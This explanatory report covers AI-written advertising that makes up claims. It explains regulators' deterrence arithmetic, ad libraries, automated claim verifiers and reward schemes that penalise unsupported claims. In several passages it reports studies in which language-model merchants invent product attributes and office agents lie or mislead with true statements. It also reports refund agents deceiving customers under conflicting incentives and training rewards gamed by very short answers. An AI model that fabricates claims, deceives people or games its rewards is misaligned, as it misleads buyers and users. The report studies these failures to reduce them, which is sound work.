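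The FTC opens far fewer cases, though they tend to be larger. In the financial year to September 2025, it filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal courts and nine in its own administrative system, according to its *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. These covered everything from hidden subscription charges to data security, so only some concerned substantiation. Over the same period, its database received more than 9.2 million consumer reports. The FTC can evidently supervise many more companies than it can newly sue, as it also checked compliance with existing orders in more than 360 matters, involving about 1,700 defendants.

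The FTC's resources are unlikely to grow with the volume of advertising. For the 2026 financial year, it requested 1,100 full-time posts and $383.6 million to cover both consumer protection and competition. The funding request was $42.1 million less than its 2025 budget.

### When a sanction is large enough to deter

Regulators don't have to catch every company if those they catch lose enough. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a sanction deters fabrication if

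$$p \times S > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of a sanction, $S$ is what the sanction costs the company and $G$ is the extra profit from the fabrications. For a careless but honest company, $G$ also includes the money it saves by not checking its copy.

Suppose the lamp's maker gains $G$ = £30,000 and the chance of a sanction, $p$, is 5%. The sanction would then have to exceed £600,000. The CMA can fine a company of this size at most £300,000, which would be too small unless the chance of a sanction rose above 10%. A ruling from the ASA or a first order from the FTC would hardly outweigh the gain, since neither normally brings a fine.

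The FTC's order makes later violations much more expensive because each one generally counts as a separate offence, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains. For the 1,550 variants in the example, the maximum penalty could reach about $82 million. A court is unlikely to impose that much on a lamp maker, but even 1% of it would far exceed the gain. The total penalty grows with the number of violations, which partly makes up for the small chance that the FTC will examine any particular advertisement.

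Competitors can also raise the chance of a sanction by bringing their own cases. If a regulator has a 5% chance of catching the maker and a rival independently has a 10% chance of winning a case against it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.5%. Rivals know the market and would probably doubt that a bedside lamp can cut the time to fall asleep by 37%. But they have to see the advertisement and pay for lawyers, and a rival whose own software produces made-up figures may prefer not to bring a case.

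### Public libraries of advertisements

Anyone who wants to check a short-lived advertisement first needs a copy of it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep public, searchable libraries of the advertisements they show. Each entry must stay up until a year after the advertisement last ran, and must identify the advertiser and whoever paid for it. A researcher could therefore find the 37% claim about the lamp even after the maker had replaced it.

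The libraries have not always worked well enough for this. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advertising library was opaque and unreliable (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission announced that X would add better search features, respond faster and publish more information about its advertisements (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

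TikTok made binding commitments on the day of the X fine. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok will show each advertisement in full, including its links, and update its ad library within 24 hours. It will also publish the advertiser's targeting criteria and the age group, gender and country of the people reached. An investigator could use this information to check whether a sleep claim had mainly reached people with insomnia, if the maker had targeted them. The commitments last five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

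Ad libraries contain only paid advertisements on large platforms, so they leave out the lamp maker's own website and its shopping assistant. Of the advertisements that the ASA had amended or withdrawn in 2024, 84% were unpaid online material, mostly on companies' own websites and social media accounts. The libraries also contain no evidence files, so an investigator who finds a questionable claim in one must still ask the maker for proof.

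### Review by the platforms

Platforms can stop an advertisement before anyone sees it, which none of the regulators described so far normally does. But even a platform with human reviewers can act late. Apple removed App Store advertisements that had already appeared 12.3 million times in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*). Apple leaves advertising review decisions to people, and has 687 moderators for 153 million EU users. A moderator who looked at the lamp advertisement would face the same problem as the ASA's software, because the maker has the evidence file.

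Platforms also have little legal reason to ask for that file. The Digital Services Act generally protects them from liability for users' content until they know it is illegal, and it doesn't require them to monitor everything. In America, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects them from liability for content that others provide. It is less clear that either law protects a platform when its own software writes the claim, because the platform has then done more than host it. Google's tool wrote the "Weight Loss Injections" headline in the Phlo case, for example, although the ASA held the advertiser responsible.

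In Britain, platforms' voluntary cooperation with CAP included a pilot scheme with ten companies, which the ASA expected to become a permanent framework in 2026. The law firm RPC's commentary, *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*, points out that the annual report itself did not set out the final obligations. Google and Meta have separately promised the ASA better access to their advertisement libraries for several years.

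### Penalties based only on complaints

A marketplace can also send fewer buyers to sellers who attract complaints. Yang and colleagues tested this in their simulation, in which the platform knows what share of buyers complain but never learns whether a listing is true. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

After each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation by

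$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

Here $D$ is the complaint rate, $r$ is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and $c$ sets the overall severity of the penalty. The platform ignores complaints up to the threshold $\tau$, which was about 7.5% in the experiments, so that it doesn't penalise honest sellers for occasional mistaken complaints. The term with $\lambda$ makes the penalty larger for well-rated sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less and so the same lie produces fewer complaints.

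Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule but lost 9% of them under a simpler penalty without the threshold. The rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers of all the policies compared, whichever of the four language models acted as merchant.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of dishonest merchants. The models cut back on fabrication only when the software also prompted them, after their score fell, to reconsider what they had done to cause the drop. With that reminder kept in memory, the share of added attributes that were fabricated fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A general reminder given at the same times had almost no effect.

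The deterrence condition assumes that someone connects the penalty with the behaviour that caused it, which these models mostly failed to do unaided. Fining the lamp's maker would likewise achieve little if nobody changed the instructions or checks for its advertising copy, although a manager who has just paid £300,000 has a good reason to change them.

The rule's other limitation matters more for health claims. A calculating merchant could fabricate just enough to keep complaints at the threshold. The share of claims it could get away with is

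$$f^* = \frac{m\,p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}}}$$

where $p_{\text{false}}$ is the share of satisfied buyers who complain, $p_{\text{det}}$ is the share of misled buyers who complain, and $m$ is how far the threshold lies above the first of these, as a proportion. If 5% of satisfied buyers and 30% of misled buyers complain, and $m$ is 50%, the merchant can fabricate 10% of what it adds.

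Buyers of the lamp who still sleep badly may blame coffee or work, so perhaps only 7% of misled buyers would complain. That is below the 7.5% threshold, so the maker could fabricate everything it added without penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails when complaints look like noise, and recommend a better complaint signal. For a claim about sleep, getting a much better signal would be hard without the trial the maker never ran.

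A marketplace could still use such penalties for claims that buyers can easily test, such as whether a watch case is waterproof. The simulation leaves out collusion between merchants, and the penalties haven't been tested on a live platform, where rivals might submit false complaints. They also apply only to false claims, so a seller wouldn't be penalised for an unsupported claim that happened to be true.

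### Whether proof should come before publication

One response is that existing law is enough. American law and the CAP Code already require advertisers to hold proof before publication, and using software does not exempt them. Regulators can use AI too, and by the sampling calculation they need to examine only a few dozen advertisements to expose a careless company. On this view, a new duty would burden companies that already comply, and dishonest companies would ignore it as they ignore the present one.

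This is mostly right about the duty itself, but it leaves out who would carry out the inspections. The FTC files 49 new consumer protection complaints a year across the whole economy, so a lamp maker could reasonably expect never to hear from it. British consumer law and the EU Directive also leave advertisers some room to publish a claim first and find the evidence later.

The alternative is to involve someone else before the advertisement runs. A company could deposit its evidence with a regulator or another third party, who would open the file only if a question arose. Or an independent reviewer could check and approve each claim. Both have some precedent. The EU authorises health claims for food in advance, and a company called Clearcast has long reviewed scripts and supporting evidence for British television advertisements before broadcast.

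The obvious objection to reviewing every claim in advance is the cost. At five minutes each, the lamp maker's 80,000 claims would take one person nearly 6,700 hours to review, or about four years. Small companies would suffer most, and a firm that tests new copy every day couldn't wait for approval.

But many of the 80,000 claims would be rewordings, since there are perhaps 30 things worth saying about a lamp. The maker could have those 30 checked once, which would take about 30 hours at an hour each, and restrict the software to them. The wording would still need checking, since a small addition can create a new claim, as BetterYou's "quickly" did. Regulators could also limit the duty to submit proof to health claims, safety claims and precise statistics, so that it wouldn't cover a statement that a lamp takes a standard bulb.

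Lodging evidence would be cheaper than checking it, but it could easily become a formality. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that mandatory disclosures fail when nobody verifies them, with American nutrition labels and laws on AI training data as examples. A regulator with millions of unread evidence files would have the same problem. But even an unread file would prove when the company had its evidence. The company could prove this without revealing trade secrets by lodging a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. It would hand over the file itself only when a regulator asked.

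The free-speech objection is stronger against checking advertisements before they run. Requiring permission delays true claims as well as false ones, and a cautious reviewer would block some true ones. American courts are generally hostile to such requirements, but in *Central Hudson* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that its usual doctrine against advance restrictions might not apply to advertising. Misleading advertisements have no constitutional protection, but restrictions on other advertising must be reasonably proportionate to the harm. The court in POM's case rejected the FTC's blanket demand for two trials because it failed that test, and a compulsory check of every advertisement would be vulnerable to the same objection.

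A requirement to lodge evidence is easier to defend because it doesn't let anyone stop the advertisement from running. The company has to file evidence that it should already have under American law and the CAP Code. The requirement would still need a narrow scope, since even having to file evidence can discourage a small business from saying something true and useful.

The better case is therefore for lodging combined with random inspections, with advance checks only where a false claim could seriously harm someone's health. Suppose a regulator picked one company in ten at random each year and compared its lodged evidence with its published advertisements and a sample of its chat records. The lamp's maker would then face a 10% chance of inspection whether it published 20 variants or 20,000. Even if every inspection of a guilty company led to the maximum fine of £300,000, the expected fine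 would be £30,000, which only equals the company's gain. In practice, the regulator would have to inspect more often or be able to impose larger fines.

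## How software checks a claim against its evidence

People take a long time to compare lodged evidence with published advertisements. A claim verifier can check all 80,000 of the lamp maker's claims for between a few dollars and a thousand dollars, depending on which model runs it. But the verifier makes mistakes, and it can't tell a good study from a bad one unless its designers have given it a way to.

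### Six steps and five lines

A verifier for advertising has to do roughly the following:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Set aside puffery.
3. Find the record in the evidence file that bears on each remaining claim.
4. Compare the numbers, including their unit, denominator, time period and the group of people they describe.
5. Judge whether the record supports the wording.
6. Approve the claim, rewrite it or send it to a person.

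Splitting sentences matters because one sentence can make several claims. "Clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by 37%" claims that the lamp has this effect and that a clinical study showed it. Each claim must also make sense on its own. In *MARCH* (2026), a model writes a question for every important number, with enough context that only that number is a correct answer. For the lamp, the question might be "By what percentage does this lamp shorten the time users take to fall asleep, compared with an ordinary lamp?" Writing the question reveals that the advertisement doesn't say what the lamp was compared with.

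If the software wrongly dismisses a claim as puffery in the second step, no later step will check it. "Trusted by 10,000 customers" begins like vague praise but contains a checkable number. A cautious design would set aside only lines with no figure, no comparison and no mention of tests, experts or customers.

Errors in the third step, retrieval, can go undetected in the later steps. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that looks up product data before writing search ads. Its first version picked products by similarity of meaning, and for "Stanley Cup" it confused ice hockey with a fashionable drinking cup. Human reviewers rejected about 15% of that version's ads, but only 2.79% after the system switched to the products that shoppers see when they search for the phrase. A verifier that retrieves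 the wrong record would likewise check the claim against data about the wrong product.

Evidence is easier to retrieve when a company keeps good records. The Procter & Gamble tool in *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* searches a log of legally approved claims, each linked to its technical documents. Staff can reuse these claims for a similar version of a product, but other claims still need technical tests and legal review. Reuse also carries some risk, because a trial of one lamp is weak evidence for claims about a dimmer model.

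*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave models a claim and the five most relevant sentences from the source, and asked them to choose between "Support", "Contradict" and "Not Enough Evidence". The models had to pay particular attention to values, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". They also had to base their answer only on the sentences provided. That restriction would matter for the lamp, because a model's training data probably includes claims that warm light in the evening is good for sleep, which are not evidence about this product.

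With the lamp's one-document file, the five lines come out like this:

| Line | What the software finds | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "65% of users sleep better" | 31 of 48 is 64.6%, but these users only said that they slept better | Number supported, wording not | Send to a person |
| "Clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by 37%" | No clinical study, and no record of how quickly anyone falls asleep | Not enough evidence for either claim | Delete |
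| "Trusted by 10,000 customers" | No sales records | Not enough evidence | Ask for the records, or delete |
| Praise from "Dana, nurse" | No statement from her | Not enough evidence | Delete |
| "The loveliest lamp you will ever own" | An opinion with nothing to measure | Puffery | Approve |

The software could reword the first line to match the survey exactly, but the BetterYou ruling suggests this wouldn't be enough. A person should therefore decide whether to remove any mention of sleep or pay for a proper test.

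### Scoring support fact by fact

Much of this work builds on FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a text into atomic facts, meaning statements that each convey one piece of information, and calculates

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{facts that the source supports}}{\text{all facts in the text}}$$

The lamp advertisement contains about seven such facts. The 65% and the 10,000 customers count as one each, the 37% line contains two, and Dana's testimonial contains three (she is a customer, she is a nurse, and she wrote these words). If a lenient check accepted only the 65%, the advertisement would score 1/7, or 14%. If each objective line counted as one claim, the same text would score 1/4, or 25%.

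Padding with true statements also raises the score. If the maker added seven true statements about details such as the plug and the cable, the score would rise from 14% to 57% even though every invented claim remained. An advertiser therefore needs to know the number of unsupported claims as well as their share.

Specialised models can now check claims cheaply. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to explain its reasoning and answer whether a document supports a claim. A claim fails if the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

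A larger model produced training examples by judging claims against documents and explaining each verdict. Si and colleagues discarded examples with wrong verdicts, unhelpful explanations or too little variety, which left 28,000 of 52,000. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer.

Researchers tested FaithLens on 12 datasets, 11 of them from the LLM-AggreFact collection. They measured its performance with macro-F1, the average of one score for unsupported claims and one for supported claims. Each score combines the share of the software's labels that are right with the share of such claims it finds.

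| Model | Average macro-F1, out of 100 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | $14.50 |
| MiniCheck, an earlier specialised model | 80.7 | Not given |

At these prices, checking the lamp maker's 80,000 claims would cost about $7 with FaithLens and $1,020 with GPT-5.2, and the difference in their accuracy is too small to matter. Earlier researchers found that 9.1% of the original benchmark examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, but some doubtful cases probably remain. The comparison also predates the strongest current models.

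The datasets cover material such as summaries, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents, so the scores may not apply to advertising. FaithLens's scores ranged from 79.0 to 92.4 across datasets.

Splitting the benchmark's claims into smaller facts barely changed the results, probably because most of the claims were already short. It raised FaithLens's score by 0.2 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by the same amount. Splitting would still help an advertiser, because it shows which part of a sentence to delete.

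### Checking the numbers

Numbers make a statement seem more credible, and numerical claims are harder for models to verify than other claims, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a paper on a fact-checking competition.

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested whether models notice a changed figure. They altered the numbers in real claims but left the matching evidence unchanged, for example turning an unemployment rate of "3.5%" into "six percent". Of 1,029 altered versions of true claims, GPT-5.4 Pro recognised 74.0% as false.

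That average probably understates how well GPT-5.4 Pro checks advertisements. The model scored only 17% when "#" signs replaced the figure, which rarely happens in advertisements, and 39% when the researchers negated the value. It caught between 86% and 93% of the four changes that are more ordinary, such as a different number, a false range or a wrong figure written in words. Missing about one wrong figure in ten is still a lot for a company that publishes thousands of figures.

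Training improved detection only when the examples included altered claims. A small model trained only on unaltered claims caught 9% of the altered ones. Its training data contained no plausible sentences with wrong numbers, so it had learned to confirm whatever resembled the evidence. After training on altered claims as well, the same model caught 98%.

The improved model performed poorly on a different test, in which Aarnes and Setty kept the claim the same and changed a number in the evidence. It wrongly confirmed the claim in 31.5% of 5,227 pairs, compared with 8.4% for the version without extra training. In one case it accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million" because the two amounts were close. Advertisements often use such thresholds, and a verifier that made this mistake would approve "over 10,000 customers" when the record showed 9,960. A model trained on both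 types of change was about 98% accurate on each test. In all these experiments the model received the correct evidence, so the results don't include errors in finding the record.

Ordinary program code can do part of the job without a language model. The checker that Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, built works in four stages:

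1. It extracts each quantity from the source and the new text, and standardises the units.
2. It flags a unit of the wrong type, or a value that differs by a factor of ten or more.
3. It looks for reversed comparisons, such as "higher" in place of "lower", and for values attached to the wrong thing.
4. It flags certain phrases that appear only in the new text, including superlatives and claims of statistical significance.

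Adding "clinically proven" to the list in the last stage would still catch the lamp's 37% line if someone deleted the number. The second stage needs a tighter limit for advertising, where writing 37% instead of 30% is a serious error.

Zhang tested several methods on 1,500 pairs of sentences based on scientific papers. Each method had to label each pair as "correct" or as one of four types of error. The F1 scores, which can range from 0 to 1, were 0.537 for the code, 0.902 for a small model trained for the task and 0.973 for Claude Opus 4.7. MiniCheck scored 0.295, but it gives only yes-or-no answers and so could not name the type of error. Language models wrote and labelled the test sentences, which may have favoured Claude, although human checking of 50 labels confirmed 94% of them.

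Before Zhang added rewritten quantities to its training, the small model accepted only 36.5% of correct statements in which the unit had changed, such as 95 °C rewritten as 368.15 K. Code does such conversions reliably, while models are better at understanding what a sentence compares, so a sensible verifier would use a model to identify the quantities and code to do the arithmetic.

A calculation can be correct but use the wrong number. *VeriFin* (2026) checks financial claims against company filings and returns "Verified", "Violated" or "Abstain". It warns that a plausible explanation can hide a wrong input, reporting period, unit or calculation. Suppose the lamp's maker had sent lamps to 60 people and 12 never answered the survey. Dividing 31 by 48 still gives 65%, but only 52% of those who received a lamp reported better sleep. Software can detect this problem only if the file records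 how many people received a lamp.

### Systems built for commercial text

A model given the right product data can write good ad copy, as Amazon's system shows. Liu and colleagues had people review 150,000 generated headlines and descriptions for 10,000 search keywords. The reviewers rejected 2.79% of them. Overclaiming was the reason for 13.92% of the rejections, or about 580 texts.

The true number is probably higher. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the decisions, 97% of the acceptances and 71% of the rejections were correct. If that sample was representative, about 4.9% of the texts were unacceptable for one reason or another, and the reviewers caught only two fifths of them. Takano's reviewer did similarly, finding about 55% of the new unsupported claims in résumés.

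*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) presents AI Realtor, which writes property listings. Yang used GPT-4o to check the listings against each home's data. Some facts, such as the number of bathrooms, had to match exactly, while others, such as the address, only had to be roughly right. The score for exact facts was the share of those mentioned that were correct.

The generated listings scored higher on exact facts than those by human realtors, partly because realtors' phrases like "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft" counted as errors. That is strict, since the true figure is in the brackets, although some buyers did complain about vague wording of this kind. Human checkers and GPT-4o ranked the systems in much the same order on exact facts, but not on approximate ones. About 100 people familiar with Chicago's housing market preferred AI Realtor's listings to the human realtors' 70% of the time.

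However, the score covers only attributes in the listing data, so an invented award for the architect would not lower it. A traceable figure can also be useless to a buyer. AI Realtor compares each home's features with those of other listings and promotes the rare ones, and it described one flat as in the "top 2% for amenities". A participant asked what that meant and called it nonsense.

In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) tested what each layer of defence adds when a model rewrites résumés. They instructed the model in the prompt not to invent employers or qualifications. Further layers checked whether technologies existed at the time of each job, and whether the rewrite had added cloud-computing services or dropped any jobs or bullet points. Another model then reviewed the result. The researchers added the layers one at a time on 25 synthetic résumés, using GPT-4.1-nano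 to rewrite them.

| Defences | Errors detected | Errors per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 2.48 |
| Prompt instructions only | 0 | 0.00 |
| The above and dates of technologies | 3 | 0.12 |
| The above and cloud services | 2 | 0.08 |
| The above and missing content | 4 | 0.16 |
| The above and a reviewing model | 3 | 0.12 |

The instructions accounted for all of the measurable effect, and the differences among the other rows are too small to interpret. Indukuri and Agrawal argue that the extra layers matter more for weaker models and for more random output. That's plausible, but in those conditions they tested only the full system and no defence, so we don't know how well the instructions alone would have worked.

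The zero is also less impressive because Indukuri and Agrawal's detectors looked for only four specific problems and would have missed an inflated sales figure. The detector for cloud services shared its code with the corresponding defence, so it could not have found anything the defence had missed. Takano, by contrast, compared every claim with the original and found unsupported material in half of the résumés rewritten under factual rules.

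The cloud-service check compares the text before and after the rewrite and flags only what is new, an approach that would also work well in advertising. An advertiser could collect every number in the evidence file and flag any number in the copy that isn't among them. This would catch the lamp's 37% and 10,000 with very little work. It would also flag the 65% until someone recorded it as an acceptable rounding of 31 of 48.

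### When the document matches but the claim fails

A verifier that compares sentences can judge every sentence correctly and still approve an unlawful advertisement. The supporting document often does not prove enough, as in the POM and BetterYou cases.

Software can help here if the evidence file describes each study as well as its result. The entry for the lamp's survey would record 48 participants, no comparison group and answers based on opinion. Fixed rules could then require a controlled study for any claim about sleep and a clinical study for any claim of "clinically proven". Experts would have to write those rules for each type of product, and advertisers would dispute some of them, as POM did.

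Implied claims are harder to catch than explicit ones because no single sentence states them. An advertisement may accurately describe a lamp as giving "a warm, dim light", but under the headline "Finally, a full night", that description implies that the lamp helps people sleep. One remedy is to ask a model, or preferably a few dozen readers, what the whole advertisement promises, and then check those promises as if the advertiser had written them.

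Advertising images need checking too. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a written rule into yes-or-no questions about an image. When judging advertising images against Britain's CAP Code, the software reached an F1 score of 74.9 out of 100, compared with 57.4 for the best alternative, and found about 70% of the violations. Such a tool might detect a nurse's uniform beside a claim about sleep, but it cannot determine whether the nurse exists.

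The evidence file can also be incomplete. If it leaves out a trial, the verifier may reject a claim that the trial supports or approve one that the trial contradicts.

Invented evidence is the worst case, because the verifier then confirms a made-up claim. An employee can cause this accidentally by saving last month's advertisement in the evidence folder. If this month's copy repeats the invented 37% figure from that advertisement, the verifier will find a matching source. Storing original documents, with a record of who added each one and when, would prevent most such accidents.

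Detecting deliberate tampering requires a separate list of trusted figures. *RAGShield* (2026), designed for government documents, extracts numbers using fixed patterns and compares them with such a list, because a language model may not detect that one passage has $15,500 where another has $15,000.

### A million claims

Even a good verifier produces mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 claims, of which 3% are fabricated. Its verifier catches 90% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims, so it flags 27,000 fabricated claims and 48,500 sound ones.

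| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Sound | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
| Total | 75,500 | 924,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 36% of the flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)w}$$

where $b$ is the share of claims that are fabricated, $c$ is the share of fabrications that the verifier catches, and $w$ is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The sound claims outnumber the fabricated ones by 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fabrications do.

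The verifier is still useful, since only about 0.3% of the claims it approves are fabricated, compared with 3% of all claims. At five minutes per claim, reviewing the flagged ones would take about 6,300 hours, compared with 83,000 for all one million. But because two out of three flagged claims have nothing wrong with them, reviewers may start approving them without looking.

Amazon's automatic checker had a worse version of this problem. It matched the human reviewers' decisions on 89.57% of the 150,000 texts, but a program that approved everything would have matched 97.21%. Of all the texts, the checker passed 1.53% that the reviewers had rejected and rejected 8.90% that they had accepted. This means it caught about 45% of what the reviewers rejected, and only about 12% of its own rejections matched theirs. A stricter setting caught 65% but wrongly rejected 35% of all texts. Most of these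 decisions concerned relevance, and the reviewers made mistakes too, so the figures don't show how well the checker would catch invented statistics.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged claims. If the software deletes them all, the company in the example loses 48,500 sound claims, and its marketing staff will probably want the verifier switched off. If the software replaces them with approved wording, a false alarm does little more than make a sentence less lively. A second verifier could also recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 24,300 fabrications and 2,425 sound claims would remain flagged, so 91% of the flags would be right. Two language models with similar training would probably share many mistakes, so a model and a piece of code make a better pair.

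The verifier flags 7.55% of claims when only 3% are fabricated, so an auditor would have to correct the flagged share to estimate the fabrication rate. The share of flags that are correct also falls as fabrications become rarer. If a company uses the verifier's verdicts to train its writing model and the fabrication rate drops from 3% to 0.3%, only about 5% of flags will be correct.

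## Training models to write only what the evidence supports

A verifier catches fabrications after a model has written them, but a company can also try to make the model write fewer. The easiest way is to tell it to be truthful, though such a general instruction seems to help very little.

### One sentence about honesty

The agents in *Trilemma* divided up tasks for employees in a simulated office chat. Two employees privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and their agents had to keep that secret while other agents pressed them for reasons.

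The researchers then added "Never lie on Alice's behalf" to each agent's instructions, using the name of the employee it represented, and a reminder that every message went out as that employee's own word. With these additions, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without them. Another 38 misled their colleagues using only true statements, compared with 34. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

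A different instruction, a strong and specific ban on revealing the secret, worked very well in the same office. Only 1% of agents revealed it under the ban, compared with 71% when the prompt did not mention confidentiality. The ban specified what to avoid, whereas the sentence about lying included no guidance on what to do when someone demanded a reason the agents couldn't give, although they were free to decline.

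A brief that asks for a striking statistic and adds "be truthful" creates the same conflict. Adding "If the file contains no statistic, leave it out" would at least resolve it. Takano's concrete rules for résumés worked much better than the sentence about lying, but half of the rewrites still contained an unsupported claim. To reduce such claims further, a company can change what the model learns from.

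### Two ways to score a pitch

Training on clicks or purchases rewards persuasion alone. The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty:

$$R = P - \lambda U$$

Here $P$ is how persuasive the text is, $U$ is the number of unsupported claims that a verifier finds in it, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. A stricter rule gives no reward at all to a text with any unsupported claim:

$$R = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } U = 0\\ 0 & \text{if } U > 0 \end{cases}$$

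Suppose the lamp's maker adds a specification sheet to its evidence file, and the sheet confirms that the lamp gives a warm, dim light. The model writes one pitch that promises only this light, and 50 of 100 shoppers say they would buy the lamp. A second pitch adds "clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by 37%", and 62 of 100 say they would buy it. The evidence file supports neither the claimed effect on sleep nor the claim of clinical proof.

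| Pitch | $P$ | $U$ | Reward with $\lambda = 5$ | Reward with $\lambda = 10$ | Reward under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, dim light | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with the 37% line | 62 | 2 | 52 | 42 | 0 |

The pitch with fabricated claims wins under the low penalty and loses under the other two rules. Its two fabrications add 12 points, or 6 each, so any $\lambda$ above 6 outweighs them. But a single fabrication worth 15 points would still raise the score under a $\lambda$ of 10. A company that uses the penalty therefore has to guess how persuasive the best fabrication could be.

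The penalty $\lambda$ also has to allow for the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier catches only half of the inventions, a $\lambda$ of 10 deducts an average of 5 points per invention, and including the 37% line once again raises the model's total score.

False alarms cause more trouble for the strict rule. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, an honest advertisement with three claims earns its reward 86% of the time, but an honest product page with 50 claims earns it only 8% of the time. The model would learn to write short pages, even about products with plenty of evidence behind them. Under the penalty with $\lambda = 10$, false alarms reduce the reward by half a point per sound claim on average, so the model would still include any claim that adds more than that.

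The strict rule can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Training like Baidu's makes the above-average drafts for each brief more likely, and if every draft scores zero, none is above average. At the 97% failure rate of Takano's original prompt, every draft would fail in about three in four batches of eight independent drafts. Putting the factual rules in the prompt would reduce that to fewer than one batch in 200, so it makes sense to fix the prompt before training.

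### Rewards for factual writing

Researchers have tested similar rewards for truth on general factual writing, such as biographies, without a persuasion term. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the two main designs, one all-or-nothing and the other proportional. The proportional reward rises with the share of supported claims, and it needs extra terms for detail and relevance because otherwise a very short answer could score highest.

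*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared them on the small model Qwen3-8B. The training requests came from real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers collected web pages relevant to each request. In the all-or-nothing version, a larger model compared the whole answer with passages from those pages. The answer earned 1 if the larger model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. A drift penalty, like the one in Meta's ad-writing system, kept the trained model close to the original.

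The table shows the share of wrong claims in long answers and the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judging model compares the quality of answers.

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, as rated by a model | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Proportional | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Both factual rewards removed many errors, but only the all-or-nothing reward did so without making the answers noticeably worse. In biographies, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly learned to leave out claims it would have got wrong, which is what an advertiser wants. The reward for overall quality did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it.

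However, this reward penalises only contradictions, so the lamp's 37% could go unpenalised, as it could under Baidu's correctness reward. An advertiser needs a rule closer to the one in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a long answer gets its point only if the reference material supports every claim. That rule also subtracts points for poor formatting, relevance or information density.

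A later replication gives reason to doubt how well factual rewards work in general. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published training methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared each trained version with the original model. Apart from an apparent gain caused by very short answers, the only significant improvement was 1.7 points out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and detail.

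The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Amatya and colleagues did not include Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward among their five methods. They also trained for less time than the original researchers, in one case for a tenth as long, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Even so, a published gain may not appear in an advertiser's own system.

To check the verifier, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its decisions. Among the claims they labelled the same way, 97% of the verifier's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A strict reward based on such a verifier would often penalize true statements.

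### Training on honest outcomes

Refund agents, like salespeople and unlike biographers, have a reason to mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* used its customer-service test, KnownLieBench, to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B hold many conversations with simulated customers who were owed something. They kept the conversations in which the customer received what was owed, trained the model on them and tested it on new cases.

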